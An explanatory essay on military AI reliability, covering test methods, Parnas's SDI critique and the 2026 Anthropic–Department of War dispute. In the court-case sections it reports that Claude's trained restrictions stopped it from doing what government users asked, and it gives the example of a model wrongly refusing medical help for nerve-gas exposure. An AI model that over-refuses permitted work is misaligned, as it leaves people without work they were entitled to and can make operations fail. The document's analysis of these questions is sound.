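# Fielding military AI beyond its demonstrated reliability: what past failures of military automation show

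## What it means to show that a military system works

Armed forces use automated systems to search for, identify and sometimes attack targets. Examples include radar computers that warn of incoming missiles and software that picks out vehicles in drone video. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples, with corrections, and it works out its own procedure for handling new cases. Before an armed force fields such a system (gives it to troops for real operations), somebody has to judge whether it works well enough.

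The judgement that a military system works can rest on a supplier's claim or on demonstrated reliability. A supplier's claim is a statement of performance by the maker or sponsor that no independent, realistic test has confirmed. Demonstrated reliability is the success rate a system has shown in tests or in use, reported with the number of trials and the conditions. These are different kinds of evidence even when both give the same success rate.

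### Capability, accuracy and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for government teams that test AI during development, defines accuracy as the fraction of a system's outputs that are correct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international definition of reliability: the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions.

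An invented example shows how accuracy, capability and reliability differ. Two drones each make five passes over ten parked vehicles and must name every vehicle on each pass. Drone A names each vehicle correctly on three of the five passes. Drone B names six of them correctly every time and gets the other four wrong every time. Both are right 30 times out of 50, so both are 60 percent accurate. Drone A is more capable because it recognised all ten vehicles at least once, while drone B recognised only six. But a commander can rely on drone B for those six types and avoid using it on the rest, whereas any single answer from drone A may be wrong.

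Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put a number on this difference. For each task they take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A system that always succeeds or always fails at a given task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Drone A comes out at 0.04 and drone B at 1. (So would a drone that was wrong about everything, which is why the measure needs accuracy beside it.)

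In one study, 15 AI models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 were run five times on each task of two benchmarks. Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still change the outcome. The tasks were civilian, such as web research and airline customer service, so the figures do not carry over to target recognition. Even so, a developer who makes a target recognition system more capable still has to measure separately whether it has become more reliable.

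### Missed targets and false alarms

A detector can miss a real target, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a target that isn't there. In war, these errors endanger different people. An undetected missile can hit the ship it was aimed at, while a false alarm can lead to an attack on civilians or to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

An accuracy figure combines missed targets and false alarms, and it can be high even when the system is worthless. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers that no attack is coming, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate. Testers therefore also measure recall, the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision, the share of its reported targets that are real.

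Reducing one error tends to increase the other because most recognisers give each object a score and report a target when the score passes a threshold. Tanks mostly score high and trucks mostly score low, but the ranges overlap. A tank half hidden under trees may score lower than a truck carrying a long pipe. If engineers lower the threshold enough to catch the hidden tank, the program will also report the truck. An invented recogniser, for example, might examine 1,000 sightings of vehicles, 100 of them tanks and 900 trucks.

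| Setting | Tanks found | Tanks missed | Trucks reported as tanks | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 70 | 30 | 20 | 95% | 78% |
| Low threshold | 95 | 5 | 150 | 84.5% | 39% |
| Never reports a tank | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | – |

The low threshold finds nearly every tank but has the worst accuracy in the table, below that of a program that never reports a tank. Whether it is the better setting depends on the use. A unit that fears an ambush and has someone to check each report may prefer it. A gun that fires on the recogniser's reports would fire on 150 trucks, which would be disastrous. Some common scores combine precision and recall into one number, weighting them equally. As the guidebook points out, decision makers on real missions seldom give them equal weight. The guidebook makes testers responsible for checking that the measure matches what the troops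 need.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve, with the share of targets found on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. A better sensor or model can raise the curve, reducing both missed targets and false alarms, but any one system at a given time still faces the trade-off. Precision also falls with the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

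### From demonstration to fielding

A new system is usually first shown in a supplier's demonstration, where the company picks the place, the weather, the targets and the operators. A successful demonstration shows that the system can do the task, but not how often it succeeds, since the audience does not know how many rehearsals went wrong. Buyers can also be too optimistic. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, observed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that weapon programmes regularly begin from unrealistic business cases, which include hopeful assumptions by the officials buying the system about how it will do in tests.

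The developmental test comes next and checks whether the system meets its specification. In the United States, according to GAO, contractors and government testers both run these tests before initial production or deployment. Testers control the conditions, so they can run many trials and find faults while there is still time to redesign the system. They test a machine learning program on examples that the developers kept out of its training, but this does not show how the program will handle the kinds of input those examples leave out. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, very large errors are not unusual on inputs far from the bulk of the data used to build and test the model, and a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

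A developmental test also repeats any mistake in the specification, and a general-purpose AI model may hardly have a specification. People often use generative models, which produce text or images, for purposes quite unlike those their developers trained them for. Testers may then have to find out which tasks the model does reliably, as well as how well it does a given task. In 2025 the guidebook described this branch of testing as still at a very early stage.

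An operational test examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, beyond meeting its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. US law, under the heading *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". Each military service has its own agency to run these tests, separate from the office buying the system. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the Pentagon test office) oversees them.

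The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. For the main test before full production or deployment, the service must use the version it will field, or one built the same way, with trained operators typical of its military users. The test must cover the threats, terrain and weather the system can be expected to face, including extremes, and the other equipment it has to work with. For major programmes, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. Before such a programme enters full production, the Pentagon test office reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The report covers whether the testing was adequate and whether the item is effective, suitable and survivable in combat, according to the *Test and Evaluation Guide*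 (2016) from DAU, the Pentagon's school for buyers. "Suitable" covers whether troops can keep the item working in the field.

Even a good operational test samples only a small part of what the system will meet. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded that conventional testing could not establish that an autonomous system would respond properly to every possible input. The board recommended simulating thousands of cases, then running live tests at the extremes to check the simulation against reality. This helps, but a simulation can omit details that a person would ignore and a machine-learning model depends on. If the software keeps learning after the test, the program in use is also not exactly the one that was tested.

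The board also explained why a system's success in business is weak evidence that it will work in war. A company can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, as in a warehouse, and can hand difficult cases to people. Few commercial systems face an opponent trying to defeat them. A military recognition system has to cope with camouflage, decoys and jamming used by people whose lives depend on fooling it.

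Fielding a system also produces evidence, and the most realistic kind, but the failures harm troops and bystanders. Results obtained before fielding eventually go out of date, because performance changes as the enemy adapts or commanders find new uses for the system. The Department of Defense instruction calls for more frequent follow-on testing of systems that change quickly, including those with AI.

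Not every system passes through all these stages. On one fast route, the "middle tier of acquisition", an operational demonstration replaces the full operational test. The demonstration has to meet the full test's standard only if the system is going straight into lasting service. Otherwise, it produces a preliminary evaluation. Much of this happens without the Pentagon test office, whose oversight list in February 2026 included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

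### Four questions for a performance figure

NIST advises anyone who reports accuracy to describe the test method and use realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. A buyer can apply this advice to any figure by asking what the test conditions were, how many trials were run, who ran them, and what counted as success.

A success rate describes how a system performs under the conditions in which it was measured. A system's tested conditions are the range of targets, weather, terrain, jamming and users over which someone has measured its performance. Outside that range, the success rate is a guess. It may be a good guess if the new conditions resemble the tested ones, but people are poor judges of which conditions a machine-learning system will treat as similar.

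The fewer trials a test has, the more luck could have contributed to the result. Nineteen successes out of 20 and 950 out of 1,000 are both 95 percent, but a system that is right only 80 percent of the time will score 19 or better out of 20 about once in every 14 attempts, and will almost never reach 950 out of 1,000. Statisticians express the remaining doubt as a confidence bound, the worst failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand frames of the same tank filmed on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

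It matters who runs the trials because running them involves dozens of small choices, such as which scenes to include, which runs to discard as faulty, and when to stop. Somebody who needs a good result will tend to make choices that favor one, often in good faith. Outsiders can check those choices only if they can see the results. That became harder in 2026, when the Pentagon ended its public weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

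Testers might define success as a correct label on a photograph or as a correct warning that reaches the gunner in time to be useful. They may also exclude difficult cases that soldiers would still have to deal with. If testers set aside 200 of 1,000 images as too blurred and the system labels 760 of the remaining 800 correctly, its accuracy is 95 percent, but it has given a correct answer for only 76 percent of all 1,000 images.

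An invented advertisement claims that a drone-mounted target recogniser is "95% accurate", and the maker answers all four questions honestly. The tests took place in clear daylight over open desert, with no camouflage or jamming. There were 1,000 sightings, but they came from four flights over the same 30 vehicles. The company's own engineers flew the drone and set the threshold. Success meant correctly labelling a vehicle as a tank or not a tank, and the first row of the table above gives the results.

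The advertisement is true even though the recogniser missed 30 tanks out of 100. The buyer knows how it performed over a desert on four fine days with expert operators. That gives very little basis for predicting how it would perform in a wet forest, against a camouflaged enemy, with a tired 20-year-old operating it. To find out, someone other than the maker would have to test it in those conditions with ordinary crews, and report missed tanks and false alarms separately.

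Whether the same recogniser is good enough depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomous a system is, the more reliable it should have to be. In their view, a system that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. An analyst who searches all the video anyway might welcome a recogniser that finds 70 tanks in 100, but few people would want it in a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack.

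People disagree about who should block the use of a military system that has not been shown to be reliable enough for its task, and about how reliable it must be. Some argue that the developer should decline to supply a system for work it cannot yet do dependably. Others would leave the decision to the military, which knows the mission and the alternatives and has to answer for the result. Others want an independent tester, with no stake in the sale or the schedule, to be able to hold a system back until it passes a realistic test.

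## The case for developers refusing work their systems cannot do reliably

The case for refusal starts from what developers know about a system before any buyer or tester sees it. Their engineers know which examples it was trained on, which runs failed before the demonstration, and which faults they could not explain. On this view, a developer should set a refusal threshold, a level of demonstrated reliability below which it declines to supply the system for a given use, and keep to it even when the customer is willing to take the risk. A company could still sell an army a model for summarising reports while declining to let the same model choose targets.

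### The developer's knowledge and duties

Much of the risk of an unreliable weapon falls on people other than the armed force that orders it, though the force might argue that the risk is its own to take. A family living beside a target has not agreed to that risk and cannot ask how often the software mistakes a van for a missile launcher. Soldiers accept danger when they serve, but they too rely on others' assurances that their equipment works. An armed force cannot accept the risk on these people's behalf, just as a city that orders a bridge cannot accept the risk of a weak one on behalf of the drivers who will cross it.

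The customer may also understand less than the developer assumes. David Parnas (1985), a software engineer who consulted for the US Navy for years, recalled in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that he had seen contractors take approaches they thought unwise because the customer had asked for them. He had also seen customers take positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in those positions. If each side treats the other's willingness as evidence, a project can continue even though nobody in it has a good reason to think it will work. By refusing, a developer stops giving the customer false reassurance.

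Professional codes give this view some support. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount", tell a client when they believe a project will not succeed, and include all material facts in their statements. If a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw. The computing society ACM (2018) says its code affirms an obligation to use computing skills to benefit society.

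The NSPE code supports honest reporting more firmly than it supports refusal. The duty to withdraw applies only when the work would break an engineering standard, and methods for testing general-purpose AI models are too new to supply many standards. NSPE does not specify whose safety counts when the product is a weapon. The code also binds individual engineers, not companies, although NSPE adds that working through a company should not change how engineers behave. An engineer who thinks a targeting system is unfit therefore has a clear duty to tell the employer and the client, but it is less clear that the code obliges the company to turn down the contract.

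### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), was meant to find ways to shoot down ballistic missiles and their warheads in flight, partly from orbit. Software would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

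Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* that the programme's office invited him in May 1985 to join a panel that would recommend research on this software. The panel had nine or ten members, each paid $1,000 a day. Parnas attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers, and resigned on 28 June. He was the first scientist hired by the programme who was known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

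Parnas did not object to weapons in general. He had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, and he remained a Navy consultant after resigning. But he thought scientists had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" for this task, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

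The argument, which Parnas set out in eight short essays, begins with a difference between software and most other engineered products. A bridge that carries slightly more weight normally bends slightly more, so engineers who test several loads can trust their calculations for the loads in between. In software, a tiny change in the input can send a program down a different path, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore make software reliable by releasing it and correcting the mistakes that turn up in use. Parnas recalled that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

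A missile shield would allow almost none of this:

- **Unknown threats.** The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Attacks on the shield itself would also make it impossible to predict which sensors, weapons and computers would still be working, or how much work the surviving computers would have to do.
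- **No realistic full test.** Engineers can fly a military aircraft in conditions close to battle. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack, with the enemy's real countermeasures, to test the shield.
- **No time for corrections.** An attack might last only 30 minutes. Programmers could not find a fault, correct it and install the new version before the war was over.

Parnas also did not expect mathematical proof or the artificial intelligence of the time to overcome the problem. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a trustworthy specification. Much of the artificial intelligence used rules taken from human experts, and he asked whether any human could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys in flight.

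Parnas concluded of the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed missile shield, that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Even if the shield would have worked, its owners would have had no good reason to rely on it. This mattered because the shield was supposed to replace the threat of nuclear retaliation. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country could not abandon that threat for a defence it did not trust.

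Commander James Offutt, the programme official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. But he said the programme existed to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. In a letter that July, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985).

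### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas had left reported in December as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. But the members agreed with Parnas that software of this size would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. They also judged the contractors' designs they reviewed to be infeasible, because the designs required software too complex to test adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total.

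The panel proposed a design in which satellites would form battle groups that could fight with little help from one another. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent in certain cases, so the shield would not need much of it. Testers could then infer how the whole system would perform from tests of a small part, as planners already did with nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can assume a similar rate in a real attack, because a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in another.

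That inference depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose a shield has ten battle groups, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together about once in ten million attacks. But if all ten run the same program, a new decoy that fools one may fool them all. The chance of total failure is then at least the chance that the enemy has such a decoy, and tests against familiar decoys cannot measure that chance, however many are run. Parnas had already warned that software designed to survive the loss of some parts had succeeded only under favourable conditions, including independent failures.

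The two sides also judged the shield by different goals. Parnas used Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport members had in mind a defence good enough to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, even if many warheads might still get through. The dispute continued in the journal *Science*, where two of the members, Cohen and Seitz (1986), replied in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy had not been the panel's job. But how reliable a shield must be depends on its purpose.

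Parnas made a strong case that nobody could demonstrate the reliability of a tightly coordinated shield, and the Eastport group largely agreed. But the group showed that the difficulty of testing depends partly on the design, so a developer who finds one design untestable cannot conclude that every design would be. It did not show that its own looser design would work against an unfamiliar attack. In May 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability of catastrophic software failure, but the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this. The United States never built the shield, so its reliability was never tested in battle.

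### Amodei's statement of February 2026

Parnas was an adviser with no product to withhold, but Dario Amodei had one. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was already widely used across the US military for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. The Department of Defense, by then also called the Department of War, wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let it use the model for anything the law permits. On 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

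Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but his main argument about weapons concerned reliability. He said frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk, so it would not supply Claude for this use. This argument does not depend on the law, because a use can be legal and still be beyond what a model can do reliably.

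The refusal was narrow. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He agreed that military decisions belonged to the department. Anthropic had offered to work with it on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Anthropic would help with the transition if the department chose another supplier.

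Several human rights and technology groups argued to a court that Anthropic's limit does not account for the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026). This is a serious problem for an argument based on reliability, because if a model picks the wrong building, a person who approves each strike can prevent the error only by noticing it. Amodei gave no evidence of how often people would notice such errors.

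Amodei also gave no success rate, number of trials or description of test conditions for the models themselves. When Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, it stated in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it "has never tested Claude for those uses" and was not currently confident that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. In the CBS News interview *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, the day after his statement, Amodei cited the "basic unpredictability" familiar to anyone who has worked with AI models.

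Anthropic's public case therefore rested on general experience and the absence of tests. That is a reasonable ground for keeping a model out of a weapon if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the model there. But this case does not show how far the model falls short, and a company that never runs the tests could refuse indefinitely.

The claim also concerned the models of February 2026. Later models must be judged separately, and higher scores on other tasks are not enough to judge them by, because a more accurate model may not be much more reliable. Updating the claim would mean testing each new model on the military task and reporting the results, including any that weakened the case for refusing.

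### Refusing on reliability or on principle

A refusal based on reliability should lapse once the system performs well enough, unlike a refusal on principle. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and the Red Cross has raised similar ethical objections.

An argument from reliability can persuade a general who wants autonomous weapons, because nobody wants one that attacks the wrong people. But someone who objects to autonomous killing in itself, and argues only from error rates, will have given no reason to oppose a system that proves reliable.

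Anthropic used both kinds of argument. Its lawyers also wrote that helping to field weapons that may kill without human oversight would be inconsistent with the company's "founding purpose and public commitments", according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Amodei also said in his statement that such weapons need proper guardrails, which did not yet exist. A high success rate might therefore remove only one of Anthropic's objections. The company could clarify its position by saying in advance which test results would change its mind.

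Parnas's case shows that a refusal based on reliability can also last a long time. He did not expect 20 more years of research to enable him to build the SDI software. Such a refusal can end only if the system improves and someone can measure the improvement under realistic conditions.

### The developer's own interests

A company judging its own product has commercial and political motives, whatever it concludes. There is still some reason to give an admission of weakness more weight than a boast, because the admission may lose a contract that the boast would help win. Parnas gave up a well-paid advisory post. Anthropic lost military business when the Pentagon blacklisted it, a decision an appeals court upheld in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

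Still, a developer may benefit from refusing, by attracting customers and staff who dislike military work or by avoiding blame for a mistaken strike. A developer can also present a political objection as a technical one, which is roughly what McCarthy suspected the SDI critics of doing. Supporters of a project have interests too. Parnas pointed out that every member of the SDI panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

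A developer's judgment that AI is too unreliable for a task is slightly more credible when researchers at competing companies agree. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of AI researchers from OpenAI and Google told the court that existing systems could not "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Both companies compete with Anthropic, though Google was also an investor in it. Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself said that decisions about AI should depend less on the heads of big technology companies.

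A developer can best answer suspicion about its motives with evidence that other people can check. Parnas published his reasoning, so the Eastport group could dispute the design of the shield without deciding whether he was sincere. An AI developer could likewise give outside testers the tasks, the number of trials and the record of failures, in secret if necessary. Without such evidence, a developer may still have good reason to keep its own model out of a weapon, but an armed force learns little about whether a competitor's model would do better.

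## The case for leaving the decision to the military

The opposing view is that a developer who knows a system's weaknesses should report them and then let the armed force decide. Judge Rita Lin summarised the US government's version of this view in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an early ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By her account, the Department of War holds that it, "not a private company", must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform.

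### Who answers for the use of force

A government that fights a war badly can lose the next election. Legislators can question its commanders and cut their funding, and courts can try soldiers who break the laws of war. The public has no such control over the chief executive of a software company. If the makers of engines, radios and maps each reserved the right to approve missions, a commander would need all of them to agree, and unelected companies would be shaping foreign policy. This would be a problem even if today's companies chose wisely, because later ones might not.

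Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeal, objects to a company having a "private veto over lawful operations". OpenAI, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril also accept that the military should decide how it uses what they sell. Their position is not evidence that their products work, because a supplier could take it whether its system was good or bad.

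The argument from authority settles who may order an attack, but it does not oblige a particular company to supply the weapon. Legislators have to grant the power to compel production separately, as the US Congress did in the Defense Production Act. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to companies that become embedded in military systems and then limit what the military does with those systems.

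That complaint is partly justified, because an army cannot replace embedded software overnight. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. In the meantime it relied heavily on the model for targeting in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. A limit written into the contract at least gives the buyer a chance to plan around it. But neither side can foresee every use when it signs, and a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" may cover a use that nobody discussed.

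Democratic accountability also depends on information, because voters and legislators can punish a bad decision to field a system only if they learn how it performed. Learning this became harder when the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. If a developer publicly states that nobody has tested its model for a task, voters and legislators can ask about the missing tests, even if the government still makes the final decision.

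### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the argument from authority into a contracting rule. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave purchasing officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also required the department to use models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

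Such a term makes practical sense. The law is public, legislators made it, and it is the same whichever company wrote the software. Usage policies differ between companies, and a company can change its own at any time. Soldiers already have to learn the laws of war, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to learn every supplier's rules as well.

But a lawful system can still be unreliable. A warning radar that misses four missiles in ten, for example, breaks no law. Defenders of the term can point out that the laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish fighters from civilians, which would make a wildly inaccurate autonomous weapon unlawful. This rules out only the worst systems, because the law sets no success rate. Lawyers also judge an attack largely by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, so a commander who trusted a supplier's claim may have acted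 lawfully even if the system does not work.

A contract term banning autonomous weapons also does not change the software. If a company deleted the ban, its model would be no better at telling a tank from a truck.

On 5 June President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment in an order, NSPM-11. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The order also places accountability for the use of AI inside the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that companies may not disable models the government has already deployed, and that the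 Pentagon must update its policy on autonomous weapons.

Under the rule on ending contracts, a company that supplied a model for some military jobs and declined others might lose all its military work if officials decided that it had refused too often. That risk would give the company a reason either to agree to everything or to stay out of military work altogether. If it stayed out, the armed forces could lose a tool that does some jobs well.

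Even so, the administration does not treat legality as sufficient. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists among the order's aims that fielded systems be "robust, steerable, controllable". Under the order, the same chain of command that wants to use the systems is responsible for establishing that they meet this standard.

### When a restriction stops the system

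A model that refuses an order during a battle has failed to perform as required, even if the refusal is justified. The military can therefore use the reliability argument against the developer, whose own restrictions may make the system unreliable. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told Judge Lin's court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" rather than merely object to an operation it disliked, the Washington Examiner reported.

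The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one. Hegseth had excluded Claude from the department's supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. A 2018 law allows such an exclusion when a product carries a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that any person may sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other harms.

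Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic both writes restrictions into its contracts and trains them into Claude. On "more than one occasion," he wrote, the trained restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He added that a later dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

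Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the risk remained because the company shapes each new version through training and the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they said the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas found it "deeply sobering" that over-restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to a Reuters report carried by Defense News. The majority also held that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

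Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious functions, and she took the word to mean hostile interference carried out by deception. She argued that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". The trade body CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, quotes this objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

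The majority was deciding whether Hegseth had stayed within the law, and it gave the department extra deference because the case concerned national security. It did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a developer must sell. The phrase "more than one occasion" also leaves the failure rate unknown. The rate matters because a model that refused two proper requests in ten would be close to useless, but two in ten million would make it more dependable than most equipment. Testers could measure the rate by giving the model many legitimate military tasks and counting refusals alongside wrong answers.

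The judges' worry about unpredictability also supports part of Amodei's case. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited the basic unpredictability of AI models as a reason to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. If a model is too unpredictable to trust with planning and analysis because it might refuse, it also seems too unpredictable to trust with attacking unless a person makes the decision.

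The strength of the argument from interruption depends on when and how a developer sets its limits. A contract ban does not itself switch anything off, although it may give the company grounds to sue or end the contract. Restrictions trained into a model can make it refuse requests, sometimes by mistake. For example, a model trained not to help with chemical weapons might refuse to tell a medic how to treat soldiers exposed to nerve gas. Withdrawing a fielded system can leave troops without something they planned to use, but declining the work at the outset cannot interrupt an operation, because the troops never had the system. The majority's worry therefore gives developers a strong reason to settle limits early and test for refusals, but little reason to accept every contract.

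The ruling may not stand. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely. In August, Judge Lin struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

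### What only the military knows

A commander knows what jammers the enemy has, what the mission is for and what will happen if nobody carries it out, and much of this is secret. In its case against Anthropic, the department cited an episode in which a company executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Either way, a supplier who sees only fragments of an operation is poorly placed to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

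The commander also knows how well the job is done now. A developer tends to compare its system with what the system ought to do, but troops have to compare it with the weapon or soldier it would replace. A recognition system that makes mistakes may still make fewer than a frightened 20-year-old with binoculars. Refusing to supply it would then lead to deaths, though they would be less visible than those a faulty machine causes.

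Suppose 400 friendly aircraft pass over an air base each month. The base's gun crew stops 70 percent of attacking drones and mistakenly fires on 0.5 percent of friendly aircraft. A new automatic gun would stop 90 percent of the drones but fire on 1 percent of friendly aircraft. In a month with 100 attacking drones, the new gun would let through 10 instead of 30 and fire on four friendly aircraft instead of two. Many commanders would accept that trade. In a month with only ten drones, it would let through one instead of three but still fire on two more friendly aircraft than the crew would, and those aircraft may have people in them.

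Only the military can estimate how many drones are coming. This gives it a real advantage over the developer, and it means no single success rate could be the right threshold for every base. But the commander also needs the four percentages, which have to come from testing the gun and the crew under the same conditions, not from knowledge of the enemy. Otherwise the buyer may compare the gun's performance on a clear day at the factory range with the crew's performance on its worst night.

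Guns that run the same software could also fail together, like the battle groups of the missile shield. An error rate measured on one gun does not show how often they would do so.

The government has questioned its own ability to judge AI models. Huamani (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told a court the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware. The lawyers were arguing that the Pentagon must be able to trust its supplier. But if they are right about the models, the Pentagon understands the threat and depends on the developer to know where the model fails, so neither can make the whole judgement alone.

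Secrecy makes it harder for the developer and the army to combine their knowledge, but not impossible. A developer can list the conditions in which it has tested a model without learning where the army plans to use it. An army can give security clearances to a few of the developer's engineers, or run the developer's tests itself on secret data. Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding test results from testers and legislators who already have clearance, because it can also hide failed tests.

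### The argument from speed

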